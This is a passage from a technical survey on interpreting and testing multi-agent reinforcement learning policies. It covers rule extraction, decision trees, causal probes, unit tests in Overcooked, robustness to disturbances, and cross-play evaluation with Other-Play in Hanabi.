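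Timetables leave out the conditions under which an agent acts. A rule includes them, so an analyst can compare its choice with the policy's choice in any situation. The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of situations in which the two agree:

F = (1/n) × Σ 1[π̂(oₜ) = π(oₜ)]

Here π is the policy, π̂ is the extracted rule, and the sum runs over n recorded observations oₜ. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise.

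Fidelity depends on which situations the analyst includes. In the warehouse corridor example, "yield to a loaded robot" and "yield to the robot from the east" both had a fidelity of 1 over a thousand recordings, although at least one would have scored lower on the staged meeting. Errors also accumulate across a team. If the rules for three robots each match the policy in 90% of time steps and their errors are independent, all three match it in only 73% of time steps.

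*Policy graphs* summarise situations and actions together. The analyst chooses a few true-or-false features, such as "has found the victim", and each combination of their values becomes a node. Arrows between nodes show which actions the agents took and how often each action led from one node to the other. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built such a graph for three rescue robots. It had 63 nodes and 577 arrows, which is too many to read, so they extracted the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks.

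The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The most probable path is therefore the one with the smallest sum of −log p, which an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find. The researchers then turned this path into a chart showing which agents did which tasks, and in what order.

Even the most probable path may be unlikely. With five robots, this path passed through 24 nodes. If each of its 23 steps had a probability of 0.9, the whole path would occur in only about 9% of episodes. Readers who see a chart of it could think the team follows a fixed routine when it usually does something else.

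The graph can also show only the features the analyst thought of including. The two identical robots that kept swapping roles near a passage were reacting to noisy velocity readings, so their behaviour would have looked random in a graph based on their positions.

### Logical rules

*Inductive logic programming* algorithms search for short logical rules that fit a set of examples. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) applied one to two robots in the Multi-Robot Warehouse. They supplied a vocabulary for describing what a robot was carrying and the direction and distance of requested shelves, delivery points and the other robot. Each example paired a situation with the action the robot took, and the algorithm looked for the shortest set of rules that accounted for the examples.

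Some of the resulting rules make obvious sense. One is to move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Another is to turn right if the robot is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point lies to the east. A third rule, to move forward if the robot is carrying a requested shelf and the other robot is anywhere to the east within view, is just as easy to read, but it is hard to see what purpose it could serve. It may reflect a coincidence in the recordings or a pointless behaviour of the policy.

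Veronese and colleagues measured how well the rules matched behaviour using an *activation rate*, the share of the robots' actions that the rules also called for. The rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. Even at the peak, the readable rules left more than two-thirds of the robots' actions unexplained.

The rate was much higher for loading a shelf than for moving. Veronese and colleagues suggest this is because loading has one clear purpose, while a robot can combine moves in different ways to reach the same place. The rates generally fell in larger warehouses, but the rate for loading remained fairly high. An engineer could therefore trust the loading rules more than the rest.

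The activation rate is a flawed measure of fidelity because it counts the actions that the rules explain but does not penalise rules for recommending actions that the robot didn't take. A rule that always recommended "move forward" would score 100% for that action. Analysts should also measure how often the robot moves forward when the rules recommend it.

Veronese and colleagues also tested which parts of the vocabulary mattered by scrambling them one at a time. The activation rate fell most when they scrambled what the robot was carrying or the locations of the requested shelves. The other robot's position mattered least, and they suggest that analysts could omit it to get a smaller vocabulary. Omitting it might simplify the rules, but its small effect is not good evidence that the robots ignore each other, because avoiding another robot mostly involves moving and turning, which are the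 actions the rules describe worst.

### Decision trees for whole teams

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of tests to the observation, such as whether a target is more than a certain distance away. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extracted trees with at most six levels of tests from trained teams. It built on VIPER, an earlier method for single agents.

A simple way to train a tree is to have it copy actions from recordings of the network. But the network's recordings contain only situations that the network reaches. Once the tree makes a mistake, it may end up somewhere it has never seen an example for. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, asks the network what it would have done in each situation the tree reached, and trains a new tree on the enlarged set of examples. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree. It also gives each situation a weight:

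w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the reward from situation *s* onwards, and Q(s, a) is its estimate after taking action *a* there. The weight is large if a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, so training concentrates a small tree's few questions on those situations.

Milani and colleagues tried two ways of extending this to teams. IVIPER trains each agent's tree while the other agents continue to use their networks. MAVIPER grows all the trees together. While growing one tree, it predicts what the teammates' trees will do and discards examples in which too few of them would choose correctly, because one agent's correct action may be worth little if its teammates act wrongly.

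They tested the methods in three simple simulations. Replacing one agent's network with a six-level MAVIPER tree left the team with more than 75% of its original performance in every simulation. Replacing the whole team's networks with trees is a stricter test of coordination. In a game where two defenders had to cover two targets against an adversary that did not know which target was real, MAVIPER teams did better than IVIPER teams.

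Against a range of opponents, defenders with four-level trees succeeded about 77% of the time with MAVIPER and 33% with IVIPER. The trees showed the reason for this gap. The two MAVIPER defenders most often based their decisions on different targets, while both IVIPER defenders mostly used the real one. The IVIPER defenders were therefore unlikely to cover both targets, and they made it easier for the adversary to guess which was real. An analyst who checks trees one agent at a time could easily miss this kind of problem.

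These percentages measure the trees' performance, not their fidelity to the networks. A tree could perform as well as the network, or better, while choosing different actions. This does not matter for Milani and colleagues, who intend the trees to replace the networks. Someone who plans to keep the network and use the tree to describe it would also need to measure how often the two choose the same action.

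### What people can predict and what they like

A faithful summary is of little use if people misread it. Researchers have tested whether people understand the explanations by asking participants questions about the agents' behaviour and having them rate the explanations. The two methods can give conflicting results.

In 2022, Boggess and colleagues compared charts of the most probable path with animations of the same path in a study of 116 people. They also compared two ways of answering questions about the robots. The older way included every feature in the analysis, while the new one kept only those relevant to the question, such as which robots have to cooperate on a rescue. Their later work on Hasse diagrams included one study of the diagrams, with 20 people, and another of the answers to questions, with 21. Participants in all these studies tried both the new method and the one it was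 meant to improve. Wai and colleagues asked 31 people to watch ten battles, first without and then with an explanation, and to rate the explanations.

| Explanation | Participants | Correct answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts compared with animations | 116 | 1.8 and 0.9 out of 2 | Significantly higher only for completeness |
| Answers with relevant features compared with all features | 116 | 5.2 and 2.3 out of 6 | Higher on all seven scales |
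| Hasse diagrams compared with a graph for each robot | 20 | 4.25 and 3.1 out of 6 | Significantly higher only for completeness |
| Answers with uncertain tasks compared with certain tasks only | 21 | Significantly more for all three kinds of question | Higher on all seven scales |
| Timed action lists | 31 | Not measured | Medians from 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5 |

The comparison between charts and animations is the clearest evidence against relying on ratings. People answered twice as many questions correctly with the charts, but on average they rated the charts no higher than the animations for helping them understand the robots. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants liked watching the robots move. A team that chose between the two based on user preference could easily pick the animations, even though they left users less informed.

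The study of Hasse diagrams had a similar result, even though participants learned their scores before giving ratings. The improvement of 1.15 questions is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.7, because only 20 people took part. Even with the diagrams, participants got nearly three in ten questions wrong.

The questions limit what these scores mean. Many had to be answered "based on the explanation", so a participant could be right by correctly reading a misleading explanation. In the study with 21 people, some questions allowed the answer "maybe" or asked for every task that could happen next. These questions favour explanations that list uncertain tasks, although a real operator would often need that information. The participants in the studies by Boggess and colleagues came from university mailing lists, and nobody has shown that experienced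 operators would benefit as much.

Ratings of trust need even more caution. Participants in the 2022 study rated whether the explanations "let me know how reliable the robot team is for completing the mission". A chart of the most probable path to success does not show how often the team fails, so agreement with this statement cannot be evidence of reliability. Participants in the study of action lists rated whether the explanations were accurate and whether they could rely on them. They could compare the lists with the videos, but could not check how the policy would act in a different battle.

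### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when mistakes could cause serious harm, people should use models that are readable to begin with rather than rely on separate explanations of unreadable ones. Her examples come mainly from criminal justice and medicine, but the argument applies to any separate explanation of a neural network.

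Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when. Anyone looking for a fault then has two models to investigate instead of one.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs without reflecting how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's predictions, found that race mattered in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She proposes calling such simple models "summaries of predictions"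 instead of explanations.

The two corridor rules have the same problem, since each reproduces every recorded action. The Hasse diagrams are also better called summaries, because they accurately describe the order of tasks in an episode but don't identify why the robots chose that order.

Rudin disputes the objection that readable models generally perform worse, at least for data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She thinks a bigger obstacle to using readable models is that companies can charge for a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy.

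The evidence from teams of agents is less favourable to her and fits the warning by Poupart and colleagues about readable designs. MAVIPER's trees lost up to a quarter of the team's performance even in small simulations. Better readable policies may still be possible, but a designer can't assume that one will be available.

Another reply to Rudin's objection is that an imperfect summary can still be useful if nobody treats it as proof. The rule "yield to a loaded robot" was worth extracting because it suggested which encounter between robots to test next. If the rule is wrong, the engineers have lost only the time spent on the test. The objection still holds if they rely on the rule to certify the warehouse as safe.

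Milani and colleagues avoid the objection by using the extracted tree as the new policy, so it no longer has to describe the network accurately. Rudin accepts this use, since she allows black boxes as a step towards finding a readable model. The warehouse engineers could likewise install "yield to a loaded robot" as the robots' actual rule. They would no longer need to know whether the network had followed it, but they would have to add a way to prevent the standoff between two empty robots.

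## Experiments with controlled scenarios

Probes such as the staged corridor meeting can distinguish between explanations that fit all the recordings equally well. They work only if the analyst changes one thing at a time and keeps the new situation ordinary enough that the policy's response still reflects its usual behaviour.

### Designing a probe

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the basic method on single agents in small grid worlds. In one, an agent walks up a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and turns left or right to collect a pill. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor indicated which side the pill was on, while agent B trained with every combination of floor and pill position. The two agents' behaviour looked the same in agent A's training mazes, where each turned left with an estimated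 probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left.

The researchers then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor. When the pill was on the left, agent B still turned left with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536. When they changed the floor instead, agent B's choices were split almost evenly, but agent A had learned to follow the floor and did so about 99% of the time.

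In the notation of causal analysis, do(pill left) means that the experimenter put the pill on the left, as opposed to finding it there:

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | pill left, floor *f*) × P(*f*)

The sum runs over the two floors. In the recordings, a pill on the left always came with the same floor, so the other floor had no weight. The experiment instead weights each floor by its overall frequency. If both floors are equally common, 0.536 is the average of 0.996 on the familiar floor and about 0.08 on the other, which means Agent A walked away from the pill about nine times in ten when the floor was misleading.

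For a team of agents, the procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that nothing in the test changes it.
2. Write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts.
3. Change one factor. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe can rewind a run to any moment, alter one detail and continue with the same random numbers, so any difference in the outcome comes from the alteration.
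4. Hold the other agents still or give them a fixed script. If the second robot in the corridor runs its learned policy, it may slow down because of its unusual load, and the first robot may then be responding to the change of speed.
5. Repeat the test with different starting conditions and with policies from separate training runs.
6. Compare the result with a baseline, such as the same scenario without the change or a simple rule in place of the network.

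The two kinds of repetition in step 5 support different conclusions. Running a thousand episodes with one network shows what that network does, which is what someone about to install it needs to know. A claim about what a training method tends to produce requires several networks trained with that method. The scripted partner in step 4 cannot react, and reactions may be what causes trouble in normal operation, so analysts should let the other agents act freely again once they have a result.

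### A map of how prey respond

Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) used controlled scenarios in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* to investigate why simulated prey form herds. A predator earned a reward of 1 for touching a prey, and the prey lost 1. Both also received a small penalty for accelerating and turning. The rewards included no term for staying together, yet the prey moved closer to each other and faced the same way when predators were around. The main arena had no walls, and an agent that left on one side reappeared on the opposite side.

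At each step, a prey's network received the prey's position, velocity and orientation, together with the relative positions and orientations of the six nearest predators and the six nearest prey. It output a turning speed and an acceleration.

Mi and colleagues built an *Agent Response Map* to see how the turning speed depended on location. They placed a virtual prey, which the other agents could not observe, at one point in the arena. They then worked out what it would observe there, fed this observation into the frozen network and coloured the point by the resulting turning speed. Repeating this across the arena showed the turning speed the network would output at each location at that moment.

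The colours changed abruptly along the boundaries of the predators' *Voronoi diagram*. This diagram divides the arena into one region per predator, made up of the points closest to that predator. With two predators on an open plane, the boundary is the straight line midway between them. A prey on a boundary is equally far from its two nearest predators.

The researchers held the predators still until time 100, let them hunt until time 150 and then held them still again. While the predators stood still, the scattered prey gathered along the boundary and settled about 0.05 simulator distance units from it. The prey strayed from the boundary when the predators moved, and returned within 30 seconds of the predators stopping. When the predators were twice as fast as the prey, the prey strayed further and took longer to return.

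Mi and colleagues also measured the map's gradient, or how quickly the turning speed changes from one point to the next, and found that it was about 40 near the boundaries and below 5 elsewhere. As a baseline, they used three well-known flocking models, in which each animal follows simple rules. Animals in these models settled about 0.10 from the boundary. After a sudden push, they strayed more than 0.15 from it, while the trained prey stayed within that distance. The researchers conclude that the boundary is the prey's desired destination.

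### Fleeing the nearest predator

These measurements are good evidence of where the prey end up, but much weaker evidence that the network has learned to aim for a boundary, because a simpler rule would take the prey to the same place. If each prey just turns away from the nearest predator, it will flee until another predator becomes the nearest, then flee from that one, and so hover around the line where two predators are equally close. This rule would also produce an abrupt change in turning speed at the line, since prey on opposite sides flee from different predators. Mi and colleagues explain the change this way themselves.

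The format of the input could also contribute to the jump. The network receives the predators as a list, nearest first. When the virtual prey crosses a boundary, the two nearest predators swap places in the list, so the input changes abruptly even though nothing in the arena has moved far. The output of an untrained network with random weights would probably jump too. The researchers did not map one for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gradient of 40 comes from training.

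The flocking models are not much help as a baseline because they weren't designed to reach the boundary between predators. It is unsurprising under either explanation that the trained prey get closer to it than the flocking models do. A better baseline would be prey programmed to turn away from the nearest predator. If those prey also settled at about 0.05, there would be little reason to think the network had learned anything more complicated.

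A probe could separate the two explanations. Imagine a single track that forms a loop of length 1, with predators at positions 0 and 0.2. The boundaries are then at 0.1 and 0.6. Now place a prey at 0.95, just behind the predator at 0. The nearest boundary is 0.15 away, on the far side of that predator, while the other is 0.35 away in the opposite direction. A prey heading for the nearest boundary would move towards the predator, and a fleeing prey would move away from it. (A prey that sought the boundary by a safe route would also move away, so this result would not settle everything.)

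The answer matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. If the jump comes partly from the order of the list, an engineer might smooth it by presenting the predators in another format and retraining, without changing the rewards.

The map also depends on the virtual prey's heading and speed, which are part of its observation. For example, a left turn takes a prey west if it faces north and east if it faces south. Analysts should therefore draw such maps for several headings before treating any pattern as a feature of the policy.

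### Retraining without an input

Mi and colleagues also asked which inputs the prey depend on. They began with SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributes to an output, and applied it to observations from 50 prey over 500 time steps. The relative position of the nearest predator scored highest for turning. No input had much effect on acceleration. The horizontal and vertical parts of the predator's position received different scores, although no direction is special in this arena. The researchers attribute this difference partly to biased training data.

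Since such scores can reflect correlation alone, the researchers ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they kept the trained policy but fixed the prey's acceleration at its maximum. The prey still formed compact groups, so they do not need to vary their acceleration to herd. This result applies directly to the policy under study, because the same network still chose the turns.

In the other experiment, Mi and colleagues retrained the prey with some inputs removed and tested the results over 20 random seeds. Prey trained without their neighbours' orientations still lined up and formed groups, but prey trained without relative positions did not coordinate at all. They conclude that relative position, not orientation, is the critical input for coordination.

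The retrained prey have new policies, so their success shows only that prey can learn to herd without knowing which way their neighbours face. The original network may still use that information, and could even fail without it, because it never had to learn an alternative.

How much a network seems to depend on its input can vary greatly with whether it is retrained after part of that input is removed. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify photographs with 76.7% accuracy, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5% when they tested a network trained on normal images, but networks trained from scratch on the altered images reached 63.5%. The retraining result alone would suggest that most of the missing pixels were dispensable, yet the original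 network failed without them. It may have failed because it had never encountered images full of blank pixels, rather than because it needed the information in them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one they set out to explain.

An analyst could test whether the original prey use their neighbours' orientations by keeping the same network and replacing those orientations with ones recorded at another moment. If the turning speed hardly changes, the network probably does not use them. Each replacement value would resemble values from training, though some of the combinations might not.

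### Maps of expected reward

In a second task, Mi and colleagues trained robots to spread out evenly over a region shaped like a star or the letter B. Here the map showed the output of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. At first the critic gave its highest values to the empty centre. As robots filled the centre, the peak moved towards the edge. The pattern was similar for the letter B when the researchers added noise to the observations. Mi and colleagues interpret the high values as the robots' desired destinations.

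A high value at some point means that the critic predicts a robot there will collect a lot of reward. It does not show that the policy would steer a robot towards that point, because the critic does not control the robots. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the information needed to predict reward perfectly is not enough to choose the best action.

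The map may also reflect the reward more than the robots' strategy. A robot earned its reward only if it was inside the shape, had avoided collisions and was exploring empty space effectively. Any accurate critic would therefore tend to give high values to empty parts of the shape, even if the policy steered badly. A more direct test would be to place the virtual robot at each point, record the force the policy applies and check whether that force points towards higher values.

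### Inputs unlike those in training

In an arena with walls, the prey instead swirled in a circle. A prey near a wall might turn because of the wall or a predator, so Mi and colleagues tried to remove the predator's influence. They overwrote its relative position in every prey's observation with (0,0), which places the predator exactly where the prey is and does not indicate its direction. The prey kept swirling and did not crash into the walls. The critic's estimate was lower near the walls, and the researchers conclude that swirling is a way of avoiding the walls.

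The input (0,0) is very odd because agents in this simulator push each other apart when they collide, so a prey and a predator would almost never have exactly the same position. The simulator also uses zeros to fill unused places in the list of predators. The network might therefore process the overwritten input as a predator on top of the prey, as no predator at all, or as something that corresponds to neither, and the swirling does not show which. The researchers also recorded prey swirling in a walled arena that contained no predators, which supports their conclusion about the walls better than the overwritten input does.

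*ReShap* (2026) warns that blanking out parts of a trained policy's input can create situations outside its training and make the resulting explanations unreliable. One remedy, set out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), is to average over the values that the missing input would normally have:

π̃(a | known inputs) = E[π(a | all inputs) | known inputs]

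For the walled arena, this would mean collecting many situations in which a prey had the same position, heading and neighbours but the predator was in different places, and averaging the network's responses. Every input would then be possible in training.

This remedy cannot separate the effects of two factors that always occurred together in training. In the warehouse corridor, every robot from the east was loaded, so averaging over the loads that normally come from the east would just give loaded robots again. The method could not reveal whether load or direction mattered. Any probe that separates the two factors has to be off-distribution.

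An analyst can choose unfamiliar situations that could really happen, unlike a predator placed inside a prey, which would not occur in any deployment. For example, no loaded robot came from the west during training, but one would as soon as the warehouse opened a second dock, and the robot's response would then matter in its own right.

The analyst can also measure how far each probe is from the closest recorded observation, and change the factor gradually to see where the response begins to differ. If the probe overwrites an input, several replacement values are worth trying. Mi and colleagues could, for example, have placed the predator far away in various directions. A conclusion that holds for only one replacement value probably reflects the choice of that value.

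### Unit tests in Overcooked

Probes can also serve as a checklist. Programmers write *unit tests*, which run a small part of a program on a chosen input and check the result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) adapts unit tests to the two-player version of the cooking game Overcooked.

The researchers first listed unusual situations that a good player should be able to handle. They turned each one into specific starting positions where the right response was obvious, and dropped situations in which several responses seemed reasonable. Then they watched trained agents and played with them in unconventional ways to find more weaknesses to test. Each situation had several versions with slightly different positions, because a trained network may respond to details that should not matter. An agent's score was its average success rate over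 50 attempts.

| What the test varies | Example | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the kitchen | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Picks it up and delivers it |
| State of the kitchen | The agent is holding an object it can't use | Puts the object down |
| Partner's behaviour | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Moves out of the way |
| Partner's behaviour over time | The partner has stopped moving | Takes over the partner's tasks |

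None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-built planning program scored 86% on the kitchen tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the tests that required watching the partner over time.

Knott and colleagues compared these scores with the usual measure, the average reward an agent earned with 20 simulated partners it had not trained with. The two measures often gave different results. When the researchers started training episodes from situations in games between people, test scores rose in almost every category. The average reward stayed the same for agents trained with imitations of human players and fell for agents trained with planning programs. A designer who looked only at average reward would have rejected a change that made the agents better at handling unusual situations.

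The contrast between reward and test results was even greater for the simulated people. The best imitations of human players had an average reward of 71.8 and passed the kitchen tests 21% of the time, while planning programs fitted to human games had an average reward of 77.7 and passed 81% of the time.

Average reward can also exaggerate an improvement. Agents that trained with both kinds of partner earned a much higher average reward than agents that trained only with imitations, but their test scores were about the same. The partners used to measure average reward were an equal mix of the two kinds, which probably favoured agents that had trained with a mix. The gain also came entirely from one of the four kitchens.

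Later work suggests why varied starting positions help. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents from separate training runs fail together because their conventions clash or because they lead each other into unfamiliar situations. They collected situations from games between such agents and started further training from them, with each agent still playing only with itself. In one kitchen, this cut the difference between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners from 61 points to 8, so unfamiliar situations had caused most of the failures there. In another, the difference fell only from 104 to 44.

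Knott and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect score on the unit tests could still be unsafe, because the list of tests is never complete. They chose the situations for being awkward rather than common, so a score of 65% does not mean that the agent fails in 35% of ordinary games.

### Searching for failures automatically

Handwritten tests depend on somebody thinking of the right situation. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let an algorithm choose the starting situations instead. Their method applies to agents that each estimate the return they can expect. Since the agents share their rewards, these estimates should be similar, and a large difference may be a sign of trouble. The method adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

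D(s) = Σ |Qᵢ(s) − Qⱼ(s)|

Qᵢ(s) is agent *i*'s estimate of the return if it takes the action it considers best in the starting situation *s*. The researchers first measured D in 25 ordinary episodes and then ran only the tests in which D was higher than about 90% of these values. Computing D does not require running the episode, so the method can discard unpromising tests with little computation. The researchers combined the method with random starting situations and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the situations that have produced the worst returns.

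An episode counted as a failure if its return was among roughly the worst 5% for random starts. In a task where one agent tells another which landmark to go to, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes. When each agent had its own network, the genetic algorithm combined with the new method found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes.

In a coin-collecting task where both agents shared a network, 25.0% of the tests selected by the combined method were failures, compared with 8.6% of random tests. Average return would have been misleading, because it was higher for the selected tests than for random ones, 27.6 compared with 21.4. The selected situations led to more very good episodes as well as more very bad ones, and the good ones raised the average.

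In a task with three agents and a shared network, selecting random starts by D reduced the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4%, but it made no useful difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies. In between 63% and 85% of the failures in that game, there was no large disagreement at any point in the episode.

Gross and colleagues also present the disagreement as an explanation of why an episode failed, but one of their examples makes this doubtful. Two agents each expected a return of about −40, with estimates 4.5 apart, and the actual return was −83. Both overestimated the return by roughly 43, almost ten times the difference between their estimates. The disagreement was a useful warning, but it does not explain most of the error.

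A low return does not necessarily mean that the agents failed to coordinate. In a task where two agents with separate networks had to spread out over landmarks, they collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of other episodes. Collisions were associated with failure, but more than half of the failures happened without one.

Different search methods can find different problems. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes the software that Gross and colleagues used, reports tests of a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Methods that build on earlier failures found specific clusters of failures, while random testing revealed a broader weakness to pushes down and to the right.

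Engineers should be careful when they reuse such tests to judge a redesign. Tests chosen because the old policy failed them give the new policy an advantage, since none were chosen for its own failures. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this problem by using situations that expose weaknesses in many policies.

### Disturbances and ordinary returns

Two policies can also have the same return for different reasons. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) describe an experiment by Raffin and colleagues on simulated walking robots. A simple open-loop controller, which moved the legs in a fixed rhythm, was competitive with trained neural networks on the usual tests. When the sensors became noisy, the networks did much worse, but the controller performed as well as before because it did not use the sensors.

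Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied disturbances on a much larger scale. They trained teams for 18 tasks involving robotic hands, drones, traffic lights and electricity grids, with 34 training settings and five runs of each. They then froze the policies and tested them under 13 kinds of disturbance. Some corrupted what the agents observed, some altered their actions and one changed the environment, for example by making objects heavier. Disturbances to observations and actions affected either all the agents slightly or one agent more strongly.

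For each disturbance, the researchers measured *robustness* (the return during the disturbance) and *resilience* (the return after it ends, starting from the situation it caused). Some policies performed well under constant disturbance but could not recover from an unusual position, and others had the opposite problem.

Teams with higher ordinary returns generally coped better with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Ordinary return is therefore a poor guide to how a team will perform under severe disturbances. Robustness and resilience also kept changing during training after the ordinary return had levelled off, so two saved versions of a policy with nearly the same return could differ in how well they handle a fault.

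Passing one kind of test was also a poor predictor of passing the others. Teams that tolerated altered actions did not necessarily tolerate corrupted observations, and tolerance of small errors in every agent did not carry over to a large error in one. A warehouse operator who has checked that the robots cope with slightly noisy sensors would still need to test them with one robot's sensor badly wrong.

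## Tests with unfamiliar partners and opponents

Li and colleagues tested disturbances to sensors, actions and objects, but they didn't replace any team members. Replacing a member can matter just as much, because each agent's environment includes the other agents. A return therefore measures how a particular combination of policies performs, so a warehouse that buys a second fleet from another supplier has to test its old robots again.

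### A cross-play matrix for three training runs

*Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs that have never met. Suppose engineers train the two corridor robots three times, using the same algorithm but different random numbers, and call the runs A, B and C. They then pair every western robot with every eastern robot and count deliveries per hour. In this invented example, they get the following results:

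| | East robot from A | East robot from B | East robot from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| West robot from A | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| West robot from B | 4 | 19 | 4 |
| West robot from C | 18 | 2 | 21 |

The diagonal contains the self-play scores, from robots that trained together. These average 20, while the other six scores average 8. Researchers summarise such a matrix by the difference between the two averages:

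gap = (1/S) × Σ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − (1/(S(S − 1))) × Σ J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

S is the number of runs, and J(πᵢ, πⱼ) is the average score when the western robot comes from run *i* and the eastern robot from run *j*. The second sum covers all pairs of different runs. Here the gap is 12 deliveries per hour.

A gap this large suggests that the robots depend on private conventions, but the average of 8 doesn't describe any of the pairs. Robots from A and C work well together, and robots from B work with neither. Recordings of the failed meetings would show that the western robot pulls aside in A and C, while the eastern one does in B. A western robot from A and an eastern robot from B therefore both wait in the recesses. When the western robot is from B and the eastern one is from A, neither pulls aside and they block each other.

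Both small and large gaps can mislead. Three teams that had learned nothing would have a gap of about zero, so engineers should check the diagonal first. A large gap can come from something other than clashing conventions, as in the Overcooked kitchen where Gessler and colleagues traced most of the failures to unfamiliar situations.

The number of runs also matters. If the robots are equally likely to learn either convention, the chance that all S runs agree is 2 × (1/2)^S, which is 50% for two runs, 25% for three and under 1% for eight. A small gap between two or three runs is therefore weak evidence that a team has no private convention.

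### Other-Play in Hanabi

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) looked for a training method that would produce fewer private conventions. They explain the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9.

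Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine interchangeable levers and score 1 point. Agents from another run probably settle on a different one, so a pair with one agent from each run would probably score nothing. Unfamiliar partners who choose among the nine at random score only about 0.11 points (1/9) on average, whereas they would score 0.9 every time if both chose the odd lever.

Other-Play finds the odd lever by changing what the agents maximise during training:

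maximise E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers, and E is the average over all such relabellings. If an agent always pulls lever 3, its relabelled partner will often pull a different lever, such as lever 7. Only the 0.9 lever always keeps its label, so the agents learn to choose it.

The researchers then applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players try to lay down cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can spend a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank, and regular partners can give these hints extra meanings. For Other-Play, the researchers shuffled the colours separately for each player in every training game.

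The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and had every pair play 10,000 games. Some agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
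| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good from their self-play scores alone. The agents' responses to hints explain some of the failures. One self-play agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents conventions that give each colour its own meaning, but it still allows a convention in which every colour hint means the same thing. The worst partner in the second group used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

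Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor predictor of its score with people.

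Results from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) show the same limitation. The paper introduces a method for training agents that do not rely on conventions. In three-player Hanabi, agents trained with the method's basic version scored almost the same in self-play (20.52) and cross-play (20.41), but scored 13.10 with a bot that imitates human players. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with the bot.

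A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores shows that agents from separate runs of one method work well together, but they may rely on a convention that outside partners don't know. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play agents tend to hint the rank of a playable card, and their partners often play that card without knowing its colour. If every run learns this habit, cross-play between the runs cannot reveal it.

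### Strangers from outside the training method

One solution is to test agents with partners that somebody else has prepared. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios in which trained agents meet unfamiliar bots. The researchers trained the bots with reinforcement learning, which let them create many scenarios quickly. They suggest that agents need to understand concepts such as trust, forgiveness and deception to do well.

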